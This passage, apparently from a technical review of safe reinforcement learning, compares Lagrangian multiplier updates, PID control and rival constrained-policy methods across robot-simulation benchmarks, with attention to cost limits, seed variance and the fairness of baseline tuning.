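The standard deviation measures the spread of individual runs, and the standard error of an average over ten seeds is about a third as large. The hopper's excess is 1.6 with a standard error of 5, which is no evidence of a real violation. For Walker2d under PID at a limit of 400, the excess is 18 with a standard error of 8, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

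Noise can therefore change the ranking when every average above the limit is disqualified. With the ant at a limit of 25, the gradient update had the higher return but ranked below PID because its average cost was 27.8, which is less than two standard errors above the limit. With the hopper at a limit of 400, both updates stayed within the limit, and PID ranked first because its return was higher by 30, less than half the standard error of the difference.

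The average cost can also be within the limit when some runs exceed it. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 25, PID was the best method, with an average cost of 16.8. If all ten runs had costs between 0 and 25, their standard deviation could not have exceeded about 12, but it was 28.3, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. One run at about 100 and nine at about 8 would give a similar average and standard deviation. The same reasoning applies to the fixed multiplier's win on HalfCheetah at a limit of 400.

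### Why the comparison does not isolate PID control

The gradient update had a learning rate of 0.035. The PID update had integral and proportional gains of 0.0001 each and no derivative term. If both updates take plain steps, the gradient update changes λ 350 times as fast as the integral term does. OmniSafe also allows Adam, which would raise λ by about 0.035 per epoch. When cost exceeds the limit by 35, that is still ten times as fast as the integral term.

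The PID runs were close to plain integral control with a very small gain. At an excess of 35, the proportional term contributes at most 0.0035 to λ. In the two-variable model from the theory section, with a damping of 0.02, a proportional gain of 0.0001 would increase the damping by half a percent. A multiplier learning rate of 0.0001 alone removes oscillation in that model, but it also produces the largest cumulative violation in that section's table. Smoother cost curves under these PID settings are therefore not evidence that the proportional term helped.

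The small integral gain may also explain the PID result on the Goal task. In OmniSafe's PID code, the stored integral starts at the initial multiplier, which was 1 in the revised study, and each epoch adds 0.0001 times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. The fixed sweep suggests that a limit of 10 needs a λ of about 4.67. To raise λ by 3.67 through the integral, the net excess must total 36,700, which is an average of 21 per epoch over the full run of 1,750 epochs of 20,000 steps. The final cost was 17.5 above the limit. The controller had probably not finished adjusting when training stopped, and the robot was still violating the limit when it earned its return of 22.34.

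On the speed tasks at a limit of 25, the same gain did much better, with average costs between 16.8 and 29.8. λ* on these tasks is between 1.11 and 1.70, close to the starting value of 1. Costs can also exceed the limit by hundreds, so even a slow integral changes quickly. The PID results may therefore depend more on how far λ had to move from its starting value than on the form of the controller.

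Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one PID setting, which they describe as the most common configuration in practice. FSRL's default proportional gain is 500 times as large as theirs. A fair test would give both updates the same integral gain and optimizer, and add the proportional term to only one.

### Violations before the final 5%

The final scores cover the last 1.75 million steps, or about 88 epochs. They leave out violations in the first 95% of training and average over oscillations within those steps.

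In the training curves for a limit of 25, the cost axis reaches 75 for the Goal task and 200 for Circle, which suggests that average cost or its spread was several times the limit during part of training. The curves average ten seeds, so they understate oscillation. If half the seeds are at a cost of 50 while the rest are at 0, the average curve is flat at 25, and only the shaded band shows the difference.

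The PID update also needs a minimum number of unsafe steps to raise λ. With an integral gain of 0.0001 and a negligible proportional term, each increase of 1 in λ requires a net excess of about 10,000, or 200,000 unsafe steps beyond the allowance at 20 episodes per epoch. With a plain gradient update and a learning rate of 0.035, the same increase requires a net excess of about 29, or fewer than 600 unsafe steps, a difference that a low final cost would not show.

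In the first version of the study, Spoor and colleagues justified their focus on final performance by noting that Lagrangian methods approach the limit over time and do not enforce it at every step. They asked whether it might therefore be better to deploy the best policy found during training. This makes sense for a robot that trains in simulation, but the epoch with the best measured return and cost is partly the result of luck, because each measurement uses only about 20 episodes. Anyone who picks a policy this way should measure its cost again on new episodes.

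### How the revision changed the conclusions

The first version covered only the four Point tasks. Its main finding was that the gradient update matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and surpassed it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attributed this to training proceeding very differently when λ changes. A fixed λ* applies the full penalty to a robot that cannot yet do its task, while an updated multiplier starting at 0.001 lets the robot learn the task first. This explanation is plausible, and it could be tested by raising the multiplier gradually to λ* and then holding it there.

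The revision places more emphasis on the frontier and on how the best method changes with the task and the limit. The two sets of results are hard to compare because several settings changed at once. The starting multiplier rose from 0.001 to 1, and gradient balancing, which the first version does not list, was on throughout the revision's experiments. The batch size for each gradient step rose from 64 to 1,024, and the number of passes per epoch fell from 40 to 20. Without early stopping, these last two changes cut the gradient steps per epoch from about 12,500 to 400, so the policy changes much more slowly relative to λ.

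In both versions, the correct multiplier rises from Circle to Goal to Button, then drops for Push, although Spoor and colleagues consider Push the most complex of the four tasks. Task complexity is therefore a poor predictor of the correct λ.

The first version also concluded that PID control "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it" because the controller is highly sensitive to its settings. That version lists a single set of gains, so its experiments could not measure this sensitivity. The revision calls for a broader exploration of PID settings, which fits the evidence better.

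### Choosing limits for a benchmark

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing Lagrangian methods at several cost limits per task, including at least one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part.

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 and 400 |

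The usual limit of 25 is not one of the recommended values for any task. It is half the stricter recommended value on Button and five times the stricter one on the speed tasks. A benchmark that sets 25 everywhere is therefore stricter on some tasks than on others.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) independently supports this. With a cost limit of 20 on every task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 23.5 on Goal but only 2.62 on Button and 1.81 on Push. Every other method in the comparison also earned almost no reward on Button and Push, so those tasks did not show which methods were better.

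Limits that vary by task give researchers more freedom to pick values that favour their own method. Using a published list of limits reduces that freedom, as does reporting the whole frontier. But the list is based on the slopes of PPO's frontiers, and Spoor and colleagues compared the update rules at only five of its 17 limits. A limit of 5 also makes an excessive λ slow to correct, since a plain gradient update with a learning rate of 0.035 can lower it by at most 0.175 per epoch.

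At 23 processor core-hours per run, tracing a frontier with 25 multipliers and ten seeds each takes about 5,750 core-hours for one task. Testing one method at two cost limits with ten seeds each takes 460, which is more practical for most groups.

### Training to a stricter limit than the one required

Because costs varied between seeds, Spoor and colleagues asked whether practitioners should train with a lower cost limit than they need. Someone who deploys one policy needs that policy to meet the limit, but if the average cost over seeds is exactly at a limit of 25 and the spread is symmetric, about half the trained policies exceed it.

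A rough estimate of the margin assumes that final costs follow a normal distribution around the training limit. For 90% of runs to stay at or below 25, the training limit must be 1.28 standard deviations below that value. The gradient update's standard deviation of 5.6 on Walker2d gives a training limit of about 18, and PID's 15.7 on the hopper gives about 5.

Lowering the limit by 7 to create the margin loses little return where the frontier is flat, but it may remove most of the return where the frontier is steep. In the steep case, reducing the spread between seeds would help more than lowering the limit.

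A stricter training limit helps only if training can reach it. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a PPO-Lagrangian variant on a simulated racing task exceeded its cost limit whether that limit was 15, 25 or 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced average cost over the last ten epochs only from 43.8 to 42.5. The runs at 15 and 35 had one seed each and used a different setting from those at 25, and training lasted only a million steps, so the multiplier may have had too little time to rise. *OmniPiano* likewise found that neither CPO nor CUP met the strictest limit within 5 million steps.

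Training several seeds and testing each final policy separately is a more direct safeguard. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, the average over 200 test episodes has a standard error of about 3.5. A policy with a test average of 15 is very likely to have a true average below 25, whatever cost limit it was trained with.

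## PPO-Lagrangian's ranking in later benchmarks and in papers proposing rivals

Several benchmark suites published since 2019 include comparisons of Lagrangian methods with CPO on other tasks and with other code. Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe include PPO-Lagrangian, while Bullet-Safety-Gym and GUARD combine a learned multiplier only with TRPO. In the suites that include it, PPO-Lagrangian still exceeds the cost limit by less than CPO does on average across the navigation tasks, but the difference is much smaller than in 2019, and TRPO-Lagrangian usually earns more return.

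### Results in Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Ji and colleagues tested their SafePO library on 46 single-robot tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. Forty are navigation tasks, with five robots each performing Goal, Button, Push and Circle at two levels. The other six are running tasks with a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, and PPO-Lagrangian used the same multiplier settings on every task. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page reports results on the same six running tasks and on eight navigation tasks (Goal and Button at both levels, with the Point and Car robots). The cost limit was also 25, each run lasted 10 million steps, and the published script uses five seeds.

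The averages below are calculated from the published results for each task. "Mean excess" is the average amount by which final cost exceeds the limit of 25, with tasks within the limit counted as zero. Safety-Gymnasium returns are fractions of unconstrained PPO's return, while OmniSafe returns are raw scores.

| Measure | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
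| Safety-Gymnasium, 20 level 1 navigation tasks: mean excess | 5.7 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| Tasks within the limit | 14 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Mean return | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OmniSafe, 8 navigation tasks: mean excess | 9.9 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 15.1 |
| Tasks within the limit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean return | 4.6 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

CPO again has the largest excess in both suites. In 2019 its normalized violation was about 23 times PPO-Lagrangian's, but here its mean excess is only 2.5 times as large in Safety-Gymnasium and 1.5 times as large in OmniSafe. The 2019 measure divides by PPO's excess cost, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but this difference in measures doesn't explain such a large drop.

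PPO-Lagrangian also exceeds the cost limit by little in Safety-Gymnasium partly because some of the robots achieve little. On seven of the 14 tasks where it met the limit, its return was below 15% of unconstrained PPO's. The Doggo robot, which made no net progress with PPO-Lagrangian in 2019, still got almost no return on Goal, Button and Push. On Circle it reached 77% of PPO's return at less than half the permitted cost, so PPO-Lagrangian can train Doggo to walk when the unsafe region stays in one place.

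Some of the Safety-Gymnasium returns are hard to reconcile. On the level 1 Circle task with the Point robot, unconstrained PPO earned 54.6 and PPO-Lagrangian 47.0, while CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO with a PID multiplier all earned more than 90. The Car results split the same way. An unconstrained algorithm should be able to earn at least as much as a constrained one, and the policy optimizer cannot explain the split because both groups include a PPO-based algorithm. Possibly the code or task version differed between columns. Leaving out both tasks lowers all four average returns but does not change their order.

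CPO's disadvantage disappears on the speed tasks. CPO and PPO with a PID multiplier met the limit on all six tasks in both suites. PPO-Lagrangian met it on five and slightly exceeded it on Swimmer in both suites. In OmniSafe's results, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than CPO on four of the six tasks. Speed tasks have no randomly placed hazards, so these results fit the earlier explanation of why CPO did well in 2017 and poorly in Safety Gym.

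Final cost also doesn't measure how safely a method behaves during training. Ji and colleagues sorted training costs into bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe" and found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO in both of these extreme bands. PPO with a PID multiplier entered the strongly unsafe band less often than PPO-Lagrangian, although its final costs on the level 1 navigation tasks were higher on average. An engineer's ranking of these methods could therefore depend on whether they judge the worst periods of training or only the trained policy.

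PID control helped TRPO. In OmniSafe's results on the eight navigation tasks, TRPO with a PID multiplier had a mean excess of 1.8 and a mean return of 6.5, both better than PPO-Lagrangian's. PPO with a PID multiplier also had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian, but less than half its return.

On the same page, an even simpler method, PPO with early termination, had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight navigation tasks, with an average cost of at most 25. On five of them its cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, which suggests that the episode ends as soon as the robot reaches the cost limit. If so, the robot can drive carelessly until the simulator stops it, and the comparison is fair only where someone could stop the real robot at the same point.

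The Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe results don't independently confirm each other. Jiaming Ji is the first-named author of both papers, and their results are very similar. In both, unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 159.28 on the level 2 Goal task with the Point robot, so the tables may share some runs.

### OpenAI's code on the same tasks

Ji and colleagues also ran OpenAI's 2019 code on ten of their tasks, which changes the implementation while keeping the environment fixed. Each cell gives return as a fraction of PPO's, then cost as a multiple of the limit.

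| Task, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI | CPO, SafePO | CPO, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 0.47; 1.50 | 0.66; 0.77 | 0.78; 1.10 | 0.81; 1.99 |
| Point, Button | 0.22; 1.32 | 0.17; 0.96 | 0.12; 1.61 | 0.70; 3.01 |
| Car, Goal | 0.43; 0.39 | 0.52; 0.52 | 0.78; 1.63 | 0.94; 2.49 |
| Car, Button | 0.01; 0.47 | 0.02; 0.67 | 0.08; 1.75 | 0.34; 3.65 |

On these four tasks, CPO's cost averages 2.8 times the limit with OpenAI's code and 1.5 times with SafePO's, so changing the implementation removes about 70% of the excess. This supports the claim by FSRL's developers that many reported failures of CPO come from the earlier code. But SafePO's CPO still exceeds the limit on all four tasks. It also earns much less reward than OpenAI's on the two Button tasks, so it gives up more reward to lower its cost.

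By contrast, OpenAI's version of PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on all four tasks, while SafePO's exceeded it on both tasks with the Point robot. Ji and colleagues nevertheless give SafePO's version the better overall score, 0.64 against 0.41, because they divide average return by average cost over all ten tasks. That ratio keeps improving as cost falls below the limit, even though the constrained problem doesn't require this. SafePO's advantage in the ratio comes from the six speed tasks.

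### Multipliers combined with TRPO

Gronauer (2022) used *Bullet-Safety-Gym* to compare TRPO-Lagrangian with CPO, PDO (the Lagrangian method from the 2017 comparison) and a variant of CPO that takes an unconstrained step and then projects the policy back towards the limit. Four robots each performed four tasks: Circle, Gather, Reach and Run. The limit ranged from 0.2 for touching bombs in Gather to 25 in Circle and Run, and training lasted from 3.2 million to 96 million steps.

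This study tested each constrained algorithm on a grid of nine settings per task, with four seeds per setting, and compared the best results. TRPO-Lagrangian won on 10 of the 16 tasks. It and CPO each met the limit on 13 tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian kept an average of 48% of unconstrained TRPO's return, compared with 35% for CPO. In 2019, by contrast, CPO had higher returns and violated the limit more.

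Tuning is only one possible reason for the reversal. Gronauer gradually reduced the random exploration in the robots' actions during training, then tested the policies without any. He considers this reduction crucial for meeting the constraints. He also chose each algorithm's setting using the same four runs he reported, so some settings may have met the limit by luck. Still, each algorithm had the same number of chances, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

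Gronauer found that no setting met the limit consistently across tasks. The multiplier's optimizer also mattered. With TRPO-Lagrangian, Adam produced stronger cost oscillations than plain gradient steps. This agrees with the earlier prediction that Adam's delayed response makes oscillations worse, although Gronauer describes the effect without measuring it. With PDO, Adam instead reduced violations, and he does not explain the difference.

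*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) built every algorithm on TRPO with the same network and training procedure, so differences in the policy optimizer cannot affect the ranking. The suite has 72 test configurations, with robots that include arms and drones. Results in four configurations chosen as representative matched the 2019 pattern, with Lagrangian methods the safest group and CPO and its projection variant keeping more of TRPO's return.

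Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero. Because cost is never negative, the plain update can then raise the multiplier λ or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The penalty keeps growing until the robot stops incurring cost, so low cost and low return were likely from the start. The experiment shows that a learned multiplier can push cost down, but it doesn't test how well the method holds cost near a positive limit, which is what PPO-Lagrangian is known for. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the multiplier's learning rate, a setting that CPO does not have.

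### APPO and the quadratic penalty

In 2023, Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. The effective weight on cost becomes

max(0, λ + σ × (predicted cost − d)),

where σ is the penalty factor. Take λ = 0.5, σ = 0.05 and a limit of 25. At a cost of 60 the weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 35 = 2.25, and if the policy update brings the predicted cost down to 45, the weight falls to 1.5 within the same epoch. In ordinary PPO-Lagrangian it would stay at 0.5 until the next multiplier update. The weight reaches zero only when cost is 10 below the limit, so the penalty grows gradually before a violation occurs.

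The added term works like the proportional term of a PID controller, except that it responds to predicted cost during the policy update instead of measured cost between updates. APPO also uses σ as the step size for λ and increases σ whenever the violation exceeds 1/σ. (The paper's practical objective subtracts the measured excess where the derivation adds it. This is presumably a misprint, because a violation would otherwise weaken the penalty.)

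Dai and colleagues call their Lagrangian baseline PDO, but it differs from the TRPO-style PDO of 2017. They cite the 2019 Safety Gym study for their baseline and state that APPO reduces to it when σ is zero. Since APPO clips the reward and cost terms separately, the baseline appears to be PPO-Lagrangian with separate clipping.

APPO did not reduce violations in the final results, because PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was already within the limit on all eight tasks. It raised return from 16.2 to 23.6 on Point Goal and from 6.6 to 8.6 on Point Button, and left it unchanged on Car Goal. The 95% confidence intervals for return overlap on all but three of the eight tasks, and Point Goal is one of the three. APPO had the higher cost on five tasks, so part of its advantage comes from using more of the permitted cost.

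The claim about violations rests on the training curves. In the Ant running task, the baseline's cost oscillated around the limit while APPO's settled close to it, and the baseline's multiplier lagged behind its cost. The oscillation appeared at all three limits Dai and colleagues tried on this task (60, 103 and 140). These curves are reasonable evidence of damping, and control theory predicts the same effect, but the main text does not report total violations during training, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

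For the oscillation experiment, Dai and colleagues gave every Lagrangian method a fixed multiplier learning rate. The comparison is still uneven because APPO's quadratic term supplies damping that the baseline lacks, so a rate that suits APPO may suit the baseline poorly. The main text of the APPO paper does not report a sweep of the baseline's rate.

### Preemptive penalties

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the learned multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as cost approaches the limit. They call the method PCPO, an abbreviation that already belonged to the projection variant of CPO. Write g for J_C − d, so g is negative while cost is within the limit. The weight on cost is then

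1 / (τ|g|) while g ≤ −1/τ², and τ above that point.

With τ = 2, the weight is 0.1 when cost is 5 below the limit, 0.5 when it is 1 below, and never more than 2. The method also gives a bonus for exploring near the limit in ways that reduce cost.

This weight depends only on the current cost, whereas a multiplier accumulates past violations. It responds at once when cost changes, but if a task needs a weight greater than τ, cost can remain above the limit indefinitely. The barrier also adds a safety margin. For example, if the task needs a weight of 1 and τ is 2, cost settles 0.5 below the limit.

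The main comparison uses TRPO-Lagrangian instead of PPO-Lagrangian, so its results apply only to learned multipliers in general. Yang and colleagues ran six seeds on four speed tasks and set each task's cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. Each cell gives the return, then the cost with its 95% confidence interval.

| Task and limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | Preemptive PCPO |
|---|---|---|
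| Hopper, 250 | 1,307; 260 ± 40 | 1,342; 240 ± 3 |
| Walker2d, 333 | 2,786; 296 ± 61 | 3,573; 313 ± 18 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,444; 467 ± 110 | 3,752; 448 ± 9 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,303; 515 ± 294 | 3,747; 432 ± 16 |

TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit on three tasks, but each time the limit was well inside the confidence interval. The much narrower spread of PCPO's costs is a more convincing difference. PCPO's average cost was 4% to 6% below the limit on every task, as one would expect from a barrier with a built-in margin. Training a Lagrangian method to a slightly stricter limit can give it a similar margin, and comparing PCPO with that version would show how much of the benefit comes from the barrier itself.

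Yang and colleagues motivate the method by stating that a Lagrangian penalty is zero whenever the policy satisfies the constraint. That is true only while λ is zero, for example after a long safe period. When λ is positive, PPO-Lagrangian still penalizes cost below the limit.

They also state a theorem that PCPO's cumulative violation is smaller than that of Lagrangian methods by a gap that grows without bound. This cannot hold in general if only violations above the limit count. In the two-variable model with K = 0.01, the plain multiplier update accumulates a violation of 740 over an unlimited run, so a gap larger than 740 would make PCPO's violation negative, which is impossible.

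### PPO-Lagrangian's scores on one task

PointGoal1, the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, appears in more of these studies than most tasks do. The table lists results for PPO-Lagrangian or its equivalent.

| Source | Implementation | Limit | Training | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | SafePO | 25 | 20,000 steps per epoch | 12.5 | 37.6 |
| Ji and colleagues | OpenAI's 2019 code | 25 | — | about 17.4 | about 19.3 |
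| OmniSafe | OmniSafe | 25 | 10 million steps | 13.0 | 25.8 |
| Dai and colleagues | Own code, called PDO | 25 | 500 epochs | 16.2 | 22.2 |
| Spoor and colleagues | OmniSafe | 10 | 35 million steps | 6.6 | 9.1 |

The second row converts the normalized scores of Ji and colleagues back to raw ones, using SafePO's PPO return of 26.3. Dai and colleagues call their task Point Goal without giving a level, but returns this high within a limit of 25 suggest it is level 1. The last row has a lower return because its limit is stricter.

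At a cost limit of 25, reported cost ranges from 19.3 to 37.6 and return from 12.5 to 17.4. The lowest and highest values of both come from the same paper, which ran two implementations in the same environment. Differences in code can therefore produce the whole spread, even without differences in environment version.

Chance could also produce much of it. In OmniSafe's results, the cost of 25.8 has a standard deviation of 35. If each average came from ten independent episodes with that spread, its standard error would be about 11, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 16, close to the gap of 18 between the highest and lowest costs. Oscillation could add to the uncertainty. If cost swings by about 19 in either direction, as the two-variable model predicted for SafePO's settings, a run centred on 25 could end anywhere between 6 and 44.

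Dai and colleagues used the original Safety Gym, while the other studies used its successor. Nobody has published PPO-Lagrangian results from the same code in both versions, so the size of the environment's effect is unknown. On Car Goal, Dai and colleagues' baseline earned a reward of 28.1 within the cost limit, about twice the 13.3 in OmniSafe's results and the 14.6 in SafePO's. But CPO in the original environment earned 36.4 at a cost of 52, almost the same as unconstrained TRPO in the newer one, which earned 36.6 at a cost of 56. The two versions therefore seem to give similar rewards at similar costs, which makes implementation the more likely cause of the gap.

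Training length probably matters less in the runs of 10 million steps. Under Adam with SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, a steady violation raises the multiplier to 5 in about 143 epochs, and OmniSafe trains for 500. But the policy may still improve once the multiplier reaches 5. PointGoal1 scores for the same PPO-Lagrangian code at several training lengths would separate the two effects, but none of these sources reports them.

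### Who tuned the baseline

Benchmark developers have less reason than researchers proposing a new method to want a particular algorithm to win, but they maintain the code, and their benchmark is more useful to others if its implementations look strong. Ji and Dai also co-authored CUP, one of the algorithms in the SafePO comparison, though the results show little sign of favouritism. CUP exceeded the limit on nine of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks, three more than PPO-Lagrangian, and its average cost was nearly twice as high.

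More seriously, the suites use the same multiplier settings for tasks that need different ones. A poor score for PPO-Lagrangian may therefore mean only that the settings did not suit the task. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the method's effectiveness depends heavily on these settings.

People who propose a method know it well, adjust it until it works and often choose the tasks, but they have much less reason to spend the same effort on the baseline. They can still produce good evidence if they are careful. Stooke and colleagues, for example, swept the baseline's learning rate alongside their own controller. Gronauer recommends testing new algorithms over a grid of settings, not only at their defaults, because a result from a single setting can mislead.

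Someone proposing a rival method can reply that practitioners use the defaults. This argument has some merit, especially for robots that learn outside a simulator. Searching nine settings with four seeds at 10 million steps each takes 360 million steps. Even if every run had an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the search would include 9 million unsafe steps, compared with 250,000 for a single run. A method that works without a search therefore has a safety advantage over one that needs it, even if the two perform equally well after tuning.

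PPO-Lagrangian has no single default, since libraries use different multiplier updates under the same name. A new method's defaults are usually the values its authors found to work on the benchmark tasks, so running both methods "at defaults" usually compares settings chosen for those tasks with settings chosen for others.

In the APPO paper, Dai and colleagues tuned several methods on Point Goal at a limit of 50, then ran them at 25 with the same settings. APPO adapted well, while some of the others appeared to need further tuning. However, the other methods all used penalties without a learned multiplier. Adding PPO-Lagrangian, tuned at 50 with the same number of trials, would be a fairer test of whether APPO needs less tuning than the method it is meant to replace.
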